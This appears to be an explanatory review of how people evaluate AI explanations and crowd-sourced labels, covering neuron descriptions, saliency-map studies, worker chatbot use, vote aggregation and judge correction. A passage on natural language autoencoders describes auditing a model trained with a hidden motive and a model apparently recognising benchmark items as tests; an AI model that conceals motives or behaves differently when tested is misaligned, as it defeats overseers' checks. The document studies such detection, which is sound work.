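In the main study, two workers judged 90 images per description. This cost 72 cents per description, or $720 for all 1,000, compared with an estimated $108,000 for random sampling and simpler ways of combining answers. Based on the trial, the researchers expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 12% of its true value with SigLIP's estimates, or 16% without them. For a true correlation of 0.20, that is an error of about 0.02 or 0.03. The error could be larger for vague descriptions, because all five concepts in the trial were easy to recognise.

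The low cost also reflects low pay. At the $10.25 an hour that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues paid, 6 cents would buy 21 seconds of work, or less than a second and a half per image.

### Which descriptions were best

The study compared five methods on 100 units from each of two image classifiers. These are the average correlations:

| Method | How it finds a description | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
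| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept from a list to the unit's whole range of activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the unit with concepts using CLIP | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Searches the names of the image classes | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the most activating images | 0.12 |

The winning method had learned its descriptions from SigLIP, which also helped to choose the images and combine the answers, so the evaluation may have favoured that method. When the researchers replaced SigLIP's estimates with 1% for every image, the method still came first, but by a smaller margin. It scored 0.18 against the runner-up's 0.16 on one classifier and 0.15 against 0.12 on the other, with standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02.

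All of these correlations are low. Workers' mistakes probably reduced them, but a single phrase also seems to capture only a small part of what most units do. Linear Explanations can describe a unit with several weighted concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". These longer descriptions scored higher in an automatic evaluation, but they are harder to understand, and people have to check every concept in them.

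The study ran MAIA on GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect on a small version of Llama 3.1, and both language models are now old. A current model would probably write better descriptions, but they could still be too narrow if the model saw only the strongest activations.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions, because they can't recognise concepts that require specialist knowledge. A correct description of what activates a unit doesn't show how the unit affects the model's output, which has to be tested with other methods.

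### Are larger models easier to understand?

People can also test how understandable a unit is without a description of it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed raters the images that activated a unit most and least. The raters then predicted which new images would activate it strongly. If they often succeed, the unit responds to something people can recognise, even if they can't name it.

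The researchers compared image models and found that differences in size, design, training method, and amount of training data didn't seem to make the units easier to understand. They concluded that developers have to design models to be interpretable, because better performance doesn't automatically make them so. But their test used images at the extremes of activation, so it partly shares the weakness of checking descriptions against the strongest activations.

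Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the AI company Goodfire. Researchers had long worried about units that respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few units packs several concepts into each. Many researchers therefore train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the network's activity into features that are easier to describe. Cammarata argues that the mixed units in InceptionV1, a much-studied network, came mostly from flaws in its design. With ordinary design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in its last layer became easy to interpret.

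This conflicts with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that design made no difference. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking whether raters who know nothing about the hypothesis predict the improved network's activations better than the original's.

### Testing whether an explanation helps

The same idea works for a model's final output. In a prediction test, people see some of a model's past decisions with explanations and then predict its output on new inputs. If the explanations have taught them how the model works, they should do better than a control group that saw the same decisions without explanations.

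The control group is essential because people can often predict a good model's answer by working out the right answer themselves. If a classifier is 90% accurate, someone who recognises every object but knows nothing about how the classifier works will correctly predict its answer about 90% of the time. The test therefore has to include enough cases that the model gets wrong.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with 64 people. The participants predicted whether a classifier would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs and the classifier's answers. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples, and half saw the classifier's scores for different objects. Everyone received £8, plus 50p for each correct prediction.

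People who saw the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The difference was only just statistically significant. The scores made no significant difference. Even 60.7% is a poor result. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so anyone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, though the participants didn't know this.

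Across both groups, people's predictions were 79.4% accurate when the classifier was right, 46.9% when it detected an animal that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one that was. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of error, 49.2% and 43.8%, which appear to cover only the people who saw maps. If so, almost all of the maps' benefit was in predicting the classifier's mistakes, but accuracy on those mistakes was still below the 50% expected from guessing. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare different outcomes.

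The maps changed what people noticed. When asked what the classifier responded to, people who had seen maps named things that a map can highlight, such as legs and tails, in 84% of their answers. The figure was 55% for the others, who more often mentioned the background or the colours. A map can't highlight the brightness or contrast of a whole picture, so it may distract people from such causes. It also doesn't show how much the score would change if the tail were missing.

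### Reading the wrong clue from a saliency map

In a simpler test, people judge which of two clues a model relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each. In one version of the training data, the caption always named the object, while in others, some or all of the captions were random words. The researchers then tested each classifier on photographs without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it was relying on the picture rather than the caption.

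They then recruited 50 Mechanical Turk workers. In each task, a worker saw four photographs with saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the classifier. The maps conveyed the more important clue only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two kinds of saliency map conveyed the right clue, the other did not.

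For cabs, the classifier relied more on the picture even when every caption was correct, but workers who saw its maps thought the caption mattered more. The maps highlighted parts of the caption, and readable text stands out to people.

The researchers had developed a different method, the TCAV score, which ACE later used to rank its concepts. TCAV scores closely followed what the classifiers relied on, but the workers did not see them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have understood them any better.

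### Why a convincing explanation can be false

People judge an explanation partly by whether it makes sense to them. A map that highlights the cat in a photograph looks right because people would look there to recognise it, but the classifier may have relied on the sofa instead.

This is a problem for the otherwise ingenious experiment in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods* (Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2021), which turned the evaluation of saliency maps into a guessing game for about 3,200 crowd workers. Each worker first saw only the 5% of an image's pixels that a map ranked most important and had to choose the right food or animal from a list. If they could not, the game revealed more pixels. A map scored better the sooner workers recognised the object.

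A method called Grad-CAM did best. Four automatic methods scored the maps by removing or keeping the highlighted pixels and measuring how well a classifier performed. None of them ranked the maps in the same order as the crowd. Lu and colleagues treat the crowd's ranking as correct and judge the automatic methods by how closely they match it.

But the game gives higher scores to maps that help people recognise the object, whether or not the classifier used those pixels. If a classifier identifies aeroplanes by the sky, a faithful map would reveal blue sky and score badly. Grad-CAM also highlights connected areas instead of scattered dots, which makes objects easier to recognise. The ranking is useful for choosing maps that people can read, but faithfulness needs a separate test, such as the tests with planted text tags in work on the kind of map SECA uses.

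In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how often people accept explanations of wrong answers, in a study with nearly 1,000 participants. Two of the four methods they tested produce saliency maps. The other two are classifiers that compare parts of an image with small patches from the training images, called prototypes. Their explanations might show that a bird's wing resembles one in a training photograph.

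In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct prediction. The researchers hid the class names and used many images of bird species so that participants had to rely on the explanations. Participants chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore contained some useful information, but much less than people's confidence in them suggested.

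The participants still valued explanations and would give them up only for a model that was 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate. A company could therefore please its users by adding explanations that rarely help them catch mistakes.

Some of the poor results may come from how HIVE presented the explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to give finely graded ratings of vague qualities and were not shown numbers that the prototype models use to reach a decision. Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in early trials. One model was a tree with 511 decision points, and participants answered questions about only the last two decisions. Making an explanation simple enough to test can make it less accurate.

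### Do the results apply to experts?

Most of these participants were not experts in machine learning or in the subject of the images. But saliency maps seem to be hard to understand even for people with relevant training. Alqaraawi and colleagues recruited only people with a technical background, and these participants still did poorly. The study did not separate machine learning experts from the rest, and the researchers suggest repeating it with experts and with laypeople.

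Subject knowledge makes more difference when the explanation uses concepts from the subject. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues talked to a doctor about the TCAV scores of a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The scores suggested that the model gave weight to a kind of aneurysm when it assigned grade 1, although this sign is more typical of grade 2. The model often gave grade 2 to patients who should have had grade 1. The doctor said she would like to tell it to put less emphasis on that sign. A crowd worker could not have recognized this problem. But this is one expert's judgement, and the researchers did not change the model to test her advice.

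Experts can also trust explanations too much. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which primary care doctors used a system to diagnose balance disorders. Those who received fuller explanations relied on the system too heavily and accepted its results even though they knew it could be wrong. Another study found that experts and novices trusted and used explanations differently when answering trivia questions.

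A developer should therefore test an explanation on the people who will use it. Laypeople are suitable subjects for an explanation that a bank sends to its customers, but their results are weak evidence of whether a radiologist would notice that a model relies on the wrong part of a scan.

### Turning internal activity into text

In 2026, work on describing models' internals moved further from single units. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

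One reason for the change is that developers often monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before an answer, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Developers therefore need to examine a model's internal activity directly.

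In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that describes a language model's activations in words. The activations at one point in a text form a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns the list into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible, so nobody has to write example descriptions.

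Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An automated investigator using the autoencoders identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without access to the training data that had caused it. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

However, the descriptions can be wrong. In one case, a description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a text that did not contain it. The training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it does not directly require descriptions to be true or even understandable to people. The tool also takes a lot of computation because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every list of numbers.

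People can easily check a claim about what a text contains, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to check. For example, the descriptions suggested that a Claude model recognised 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark as a test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Crowd workers can't confirm this by reading the problems, whereas they can confirm that a photograph contains a lizard by looking at it. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them with other methods before relying on them.

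A prediction test could provide some of this evidence. When a Claude model wrote a rhyming couplet, the tool's descriptions indicated that, before writing the second line, the model had settled on "rabbit" as its last word. Researchers could show such descriptions to one group of people, show another group only the first line, and ask both to predict the rhyme. If the first group did much better, the descriptions would contain information about what the model was going to write. The test would need many couplets with less predictable endings, because the second group might guess an obvious rhyme.

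Anthropic used the tool in its pre-deployment audits of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, but in May 2026 it considered the tool too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. In December, Lindsey wrote that improving, evaluating and deploying methods for inspecting models' internal activity had become more urgent, because models' written reasoning may reveal less and less of what they are doing.

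## Getting trustworthy answers from crowd workers

Even careful workers make mistakes, and others skim the question, click at random or hand the task to a chatbot. Requesters therefore screen workers, check their answers and combine several answers to the same question.

### What each check catches

| Check | What it catches | Whom it can wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification, such as a minimum approval rate | Workers whose answers requesters have often rejected | Newcomers, and workers who suffered unfair rejections |
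| Test questions | Workers who don't read or don't understand the task | People who slip once or read an ambiguous question differently |
| Time limits | Random clicking, abandoned tasks | Practised workers, slow readers, people who use a screen reader |
| Repeated judgements | Isolated mistakes | Specialists and minorities whom the others outvote |
| Review by a person | Irrelevant or copied answers | People whose writing seems odd to the reviewer |

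A high approval rate is weak evidence of good work. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025 and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 98%. They still suspected 84% of the Mechanical Turk workers of using a language model, compared with 8% on Prolific.

Test questions exclude some attentive people. Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, reports a trial by his employer, Prolific, in which 14% of 125 highly rated workers failed standard attention checks such as "please select 'strongly agree'". The survey had four of these questions, and someone who answers each correctly 96% of the time has a 15% chance of missing at least one. A requester who allows one mistake will therefore exclude fewer honest workers.

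A minimum completion time catches people who click through a task, but it would have missed most of Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users, who took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. A reading comprehension question worked better. Only 67% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot the researchers tried got it right. Xu and Malkin think the suspected users had a chatbot write their written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

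Reviewers can look for answers that make no sense or that a person is unlikely to have written. Pew Research Center had two people independently code 300 written answers, and one of the codes was "probable AI". It covered phrases such as "As an AI" but also "an overly formal style", which could describe the writing of a person who learned English from textbooks. Researchers have overreacted to bad data before. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, a 2022 paper attributed 97% of the responses in one sample to bots, and later papers argued that people had written most of the poor ones.

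### Why three answers are better than one

Suppose three workers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such workers, this rises to 94.2%.

If all three workers make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and the requester has paid for two extra answers that add nothing. Most real tasks fall between this case and fully independent mistakes. Suppose every worker gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. If each worker is still right 80% of the time overall, a majority of three is right only 86.9% of the time, and adding workers cannot raise this above 90%.

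Majority voting lowers accuracy when most workers are wrong. If each worker is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a medical scan, a majority vote of three is right 35.2% of the time.

### Dawid and Skene's method

A majority vote counts a careless worker as much as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each worker's error rates and the true answers together, without any known answers. They developed it for medical records, to work out patients' true responses from several recorded versions, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label videos of people who looked bored or engaged, sets out the steps:

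1. Take the most common answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each worker's answers with these guesses to estimate how often the worker makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the most likely true answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or the set number of rounds is over.

The usual version works with probabilities instead of firm guesses. Suppose workers have judged whether 1,000 chatbot replies are harmful. The current probabilities that each reply is harmless add up to 800 across all the replies and 320 across those Ben called harmful. Ben's estimated false-alarm rate is 320 / 800, or 40%.

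For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives a formula that amounts to:

probability that the truth is *k* ∝ π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*) × θ₂(*k*) × θ₃(*k*)

Here π(*k*) is the share of all items whose true label is *k*. Each θ(*k*) is how often one worker gives the answer they gave here when the true label is *k*. The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

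Say that 20% of the replies are harmful. Ann, Ben and Carl each recognise 90% of the harmful ones, but Ann wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless ones, while Ben and Carl flag 40%. For one reply, Ben and Carl answer "harmful" and Ann answers "harmless":

- harmful: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.016
- harmless: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.122

The probability that the reply is harmful is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.122), or about 12%, although it would count as harmful under a majority vote. Oikarinen and colleagues used a similar calculation for neuron descriptions, but with one error rate for all workers.

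The method beats majority voting when workers make different kinds of mistakes. It needs enough answers from each worker to estimate their error rates, so it adds little if most people do one short task and leave. It also treats every question as equally hard. An extension called GLAD gives each worker an ability α and each question an easiness β, and sets the chance of a correct answer at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). A worker with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 but only 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

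*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that Dawid and Skene's method assumes workers' answers are independent once the true answer is fixed. This assumption fails if, for example, Ben and Carl paste every question into the same chatbot. They will usually agree, and the method will treat their agreement as evidence that both are accurate. When Ann disagrees with them, it will count her answer as wrong, even if she is right.

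### When to keep the disagreement

Both methods assume that each question has one right answer and that anyone who gives a different one is mistaken. This is reasonable when workers are labeling a photograph of a lizard, but less so when they are deciding whether a chatbot's reply is offensive.

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. The researchers suggest that generations of racist violence made Black raters more alert to the reference. A requester who hired only the White raters would have concluded that most people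 did not consider the conversation unsafe.

This is a single conversation, chosen as an illustration, and the groups are small, but the pattern also appears in larger collections. The *DICES Dataset* (2023) contains more than 2.5 million safety ratings of chatbot conversations from almost 300 people of varied backgrounds. The diverse raters disagreed much more often, which the researchers see as a challenge to the practice of giving each conversation one "gold" label. Some demographic characteristics mattered more than others. For images, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that Black raters systematically disagreed with other groups, and that diverse raters and experts often disagreed about pictures that reflected bias.

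Dawid and Skene's method would handle such cases poorly. If Black raters were a minority of the workers, it would count their differing views as errors and give their answers less weight on every other conversation.

Requesters still have to separate real differences of opinion from carelessness. Random clicking should produce similar disagreement in every group and on every item, so a difference between groups on particular items is probably meaningful. Requesters can also ask the same people again later, since someone with a real opinion will usually give the same answer. Disagreement can also come from unclear instructions, which workers can often identify. Yang and colleagues describe a process in which workers point out ambiguous instructions and the requester clarifies them before labelling begins.

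When the disagreement is real, the requester should keep a record of what share of each group gave each answer. The developer then has to decide how to respond, because no method of combining votes can settle, for instance, whether to change a reply that most people accept but one group finds threatening.

### How many workers use AI

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it was 99% accurate on held-back examples. It attributed 33% to 46% of the workers' new summaries to a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. There were only 46 new summaries, so the plausible range for the lower estimate is 20% to 45%.

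The next month, the researchers and three others repeated the task on Prolific, and about a third of the summaries again seemed to come from a model (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). The suspected summaries were much more alike than the human ones, but they kept more of the essential keywords (40% against 31%), so a requester who checked only for quality would have preferred them.

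Later estimates vary enormously:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin, data from 2025 | Workers suspected of using a model in a survey about drones | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026 | Responses flagged as automated, on ten platforms | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026 | Participants who failed tests for AI, on seven platforms | 6–41% |
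| Sehgal and colleagues, 2026 | Prolific submissions in which ChatGPT helped | 1% |

The most direct evidence of how often crowd workers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched 712,930 submissions with the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and this share did not rise in more than three years. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because most of these workers also used other AI services, or lower, because the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT.

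These results are compatible with the 2023 estimates because chatbots save the most effort on long writing tasks, and most Prolific studies are other kinds of task. People who ask workers to explain a model's error or write a test case should therefore expect chatbot use above 1%.

An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. Westwood (2025) built one that passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*). In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific, a platform that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

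The two 2026 surveys of platforms differ on how common AI agents are. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) recruited 5,200 respondents and found hardly any agents outside Mechanical Turk. The responses flagged on Mechanical Turk were of poor quality and looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders cannot test, according to a complaint by Westwood quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that on every platform at least 6% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who were inattentive or asked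 a chatbot for help.

Mechanical Turk, the worst-affected platform, has closed. Most experiments that used its workers to find or explain models' errors took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

### Detecting AI answers

Prolific tested seven methods on 125 people and 125 surveys completed by five AI agents. Gordon reports these results:

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
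|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Pairs of questions that should have consistent answers | 30% | 15% |
| Questions that people should be unable to answer | 47% | 31% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Mouse movements | 94% | 4% |
| reCAPTCHA, Google's automatic bot score | 96% | 7% |
| Prolific's own check | 100% | 0% |

Prolific sells the winning method. Also, 125 people are too few to show that the method never makes a mistake, since a check that wrongly flagged 2% of people would still have a reasonable chance of passing this test.

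Even a small rate of false alarms matters when agents are rare. If 10 of 1,000 participants are agents, tracking mouse movements would catch about 9 of them but wrongly flag about 40 people, so about four in five of those flagged would be human.

*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents, each on 40 runs of a survey. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check reliably caught them all. Logging attempts to paste text caught two agents every time and never caught the other seven. reCAPTCHA caught two agents every time but missed three others completely, partly because the researchers set a more lenient threshold than Prolific had. Three of the agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost nothing per survey except electricity, so low pay may soon no longer deter people from using agents.

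Rilla and colleagues' agents differed from people most in their written answers. But this was a difference between group averages, and identifying a single respondent is harder. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate real respondents, including their writing style. When set to wrongly flag 5% of people, the best existing text detectors caught only 12% of the agents. A new method that analyzes all of a respondent's answers together caught 28%. It relies on differences in how people and agents fill in surveys. People skip optional questions and sometimes answer in two words, while the agents' answers were more even in length. In one survey, the agents filled in ten fields where people filled in two.

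Copying and pasting is usually the best clue that a worker got help from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text as many times as there were written questions, and anyone who admitted using AI. These rules could wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in a separate program, and they miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Prolific's check also uses copying and pasting, and the company reports a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. But the check covers only written questions, and Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the chatbot-assisted submissions involved multiple choice, ratings or exact answers.

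Preventive measures reduce workers' use of language models somewhat. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, directly asking workers not to use one and showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Blocking copy and paste had a similar effect, but it removes the best evidence of cheating. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the workers gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

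### Why AI answers are a bigger problem when the crowd is testing AI

Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer, and a requester asks three workers whether it is correct. If two of them rely on a chatbot that makes the same mistake, the majority will approve the false answer, however careful the third worker is. The two workers may also pass every test question, because their chatbot gets ordinary questions right. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) describes the general danger as data that look human but contain "systematic, model-shaped distortions".

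The same problem affects workers' ideas about what to test. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected chatbot users named a scientist or technologist, six of them Alan Turing, while only one of the other 153 participants did. Test cases from such workers would probably be just as repetitive and would omit those a language model would not produce, which are the main reason to hire people. Querying a language model directly is cheaper, and the requester can then allow for its known errors as a judge.

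These studies covered surveys and summaries, so they do not measure how often workers who test AI systems repeat the systems' mistakes. A requester could measure this by including test questions that people find easy but current chatbots get wrong, and replacing those questions as chatbots improve. Sehgal and colleagues also recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. Excluding the 5% who used ChatGPT most often would have cut the assisted share from 1% to 0.4%.

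Workers currently risk little by submitting assisted work. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that researchers confirmed had broken an explicit ban and that had a payment decision.

### Pay

Refusing to pay for suspicious work would punish many honest people, because every detection method makes mistakes. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the workers they suspected. Requesters can do the same and leave doubtful answers out of the analysis.

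Kauffman writes that work on Mechanical Turk was typically underpaid, although a few institutions followed fair-pay guidelines. Amazon and its supporters replied that the platform was never meant to provide a full-time job, and others said workers chose to accept low pay. Kauffman, who began working there in 2015 after a serious illness, says she had no meaningful choice. Single parents, carers and disabled people were in a similar position.

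Low pay can also cost more in the end. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues found that platforms with their own pools of participants charged more but cost the least per usable response. But higher pay does not prevent AI use. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, perhaps because they required more work.

How requesters pay workers also matters. In Anthropic's red-teaming study, a fixed price per item encouraged workers to work quickly. If requesters pay only for errors found, workers earn nothing for searches that find none.

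### Disturbing content

People who test a chatbot for hate speech or violent content have to read what it writes, and so do the people who check their reports. In January 2023, *TIME* reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and self-harm for OpenAI, to help build a filter for ChatGPT. They worked for an outsourcing company, Sama, and took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. All four workers *TIME* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

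Sama said it offered individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, but the workers said the sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to be productive. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could have individual counselling and refuse tasks without penalty, and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. A developer that relies on a contractor's safeguards should therefore ask the workers whether they can use them.

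Letting testers choose their topics, as Anthropic did, protects them but leaves a subject untested if everyone avoids it. It does less for reviewers, who have to read whatever the testers produced. Reviewers need advance warning of the content and the right to skip an item without losing pay.

Changing how the material looks can also help. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that showing images in greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact on professional content reviewers, while blurring the images completely made the work difficult. Greyscale does not help with text, and it would not suit every test of an image model, since a reviewer may need colour to recognise blood, for example.

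## Combining human judgements with automated checks

An automated judge can score 10,000 chatbot replies quickly and cheaply, but its scores alone don't show how many of them are wrong. A developer can combine the judge with people in three ways. People can score a random sample of the replies, and the developer can use their scores to correct the judge's overall result. People can take over only the replies that the judge scores with low confidence. Or they can score every reply with an AI's help.

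### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Suppose a judge flags 9% of a chatbot's replies as harmful. If the harmless replies it wrongly flags outnumber the harmful ones it misses, the true rate is lower than 9%. Having the judge score another 10,000 replies would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to correct such errors, building on a method that survey statisticians had long used. People score a random sample that the judge also scores, and the estimate is:

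failure rate = mean of the judge's scores over all outputs + mean of (human score − judge's score) over the sample

Each score is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The second mean cancels the judge's bias, whatever causes it, so the developer does not need to know how the judge works. But the method treats the human score as correct, so the developer must first combine the workers' answers into one reliable score per output.

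The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate, is:

standard error = √(variance of the judge's scores / *N* + variance of (human − judge) / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of outputs that only the judge scores, and *n* is the number that both score. The true rate is usually within two standard errors of the estimate.

Suppose *N* is 10,000, *n* is 500, and people find 30 failures among the 500. Without any judge, the estimated failure rate is 6%, with a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 500), or 1.06 percentage points.

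A noisy judge might flag 45 of the 500 replies scored by people, catching 25 of the 30 failures, missing 5 and raising 20 false alarms. It would then disagree with people on 25 replies. If it also flags 9% of the 10,000, the estimate is 9% + (30 − 45) / 500 = 6%. The differences between human and judge have a variance of 25/500 − 0.03² = 0.0491, so the standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 10,000 + 0.0491 / 500), or 1.03 percentage points. The developer could achieve the same precision without the judge by paying people to score another 30 replies.

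An accurate judge might flag 33 of the 500, disagree with people on 5, and flag 7% of the 10,000. The estimate is then 7% + (30 − 33) / 500 = 6.4%, with a standard error of 0.51 points. Without the judge, people would have to score more than 2,000 replies to get the same standard error.

The accurate judge saves so much work because most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 replies that people scored. If the judge rarely disagrees with people, a small sample is enough to measure its bias. The noisy judge is wrong on 5% of replies and the chatbot fails on 6%, so measuring the judge's mistakes is almost as hard as measuring the chatbot's failures. A program that never flagged anything would agree with people 94% of the time, only slightly less than the noisy judge's 95%.

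A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores a weight, usually between 0 and 1, based on how well they match the human scores. At a weight of 0, the estimate uses only the human scores. The noisy judge would get a weight of 0.52, which lowers the standard error to 0.82 points, about as precise as using 850 human scores. Even a mediocre judge can therefore help if the developer does not give its scores too much weight.

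The weight must itself be estimated, though, and a very small sample may give a bad estimate. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference sometimes does worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. Its software, evalstats, therefore requires at least 15 human labels. That is a bare minimum, since 15 replies from a chatbot that fails 6% of the time would contain about one failure.

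### How much work a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many human labels an automated judge can save. If the judge scores outputs correctly no more often than the model it is judging succeeds at its task, no unbiased correction based on a random sample can reduce the number of human labels by more than half, however many outputs the judge scores. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could at best reduce the number to a quarter.

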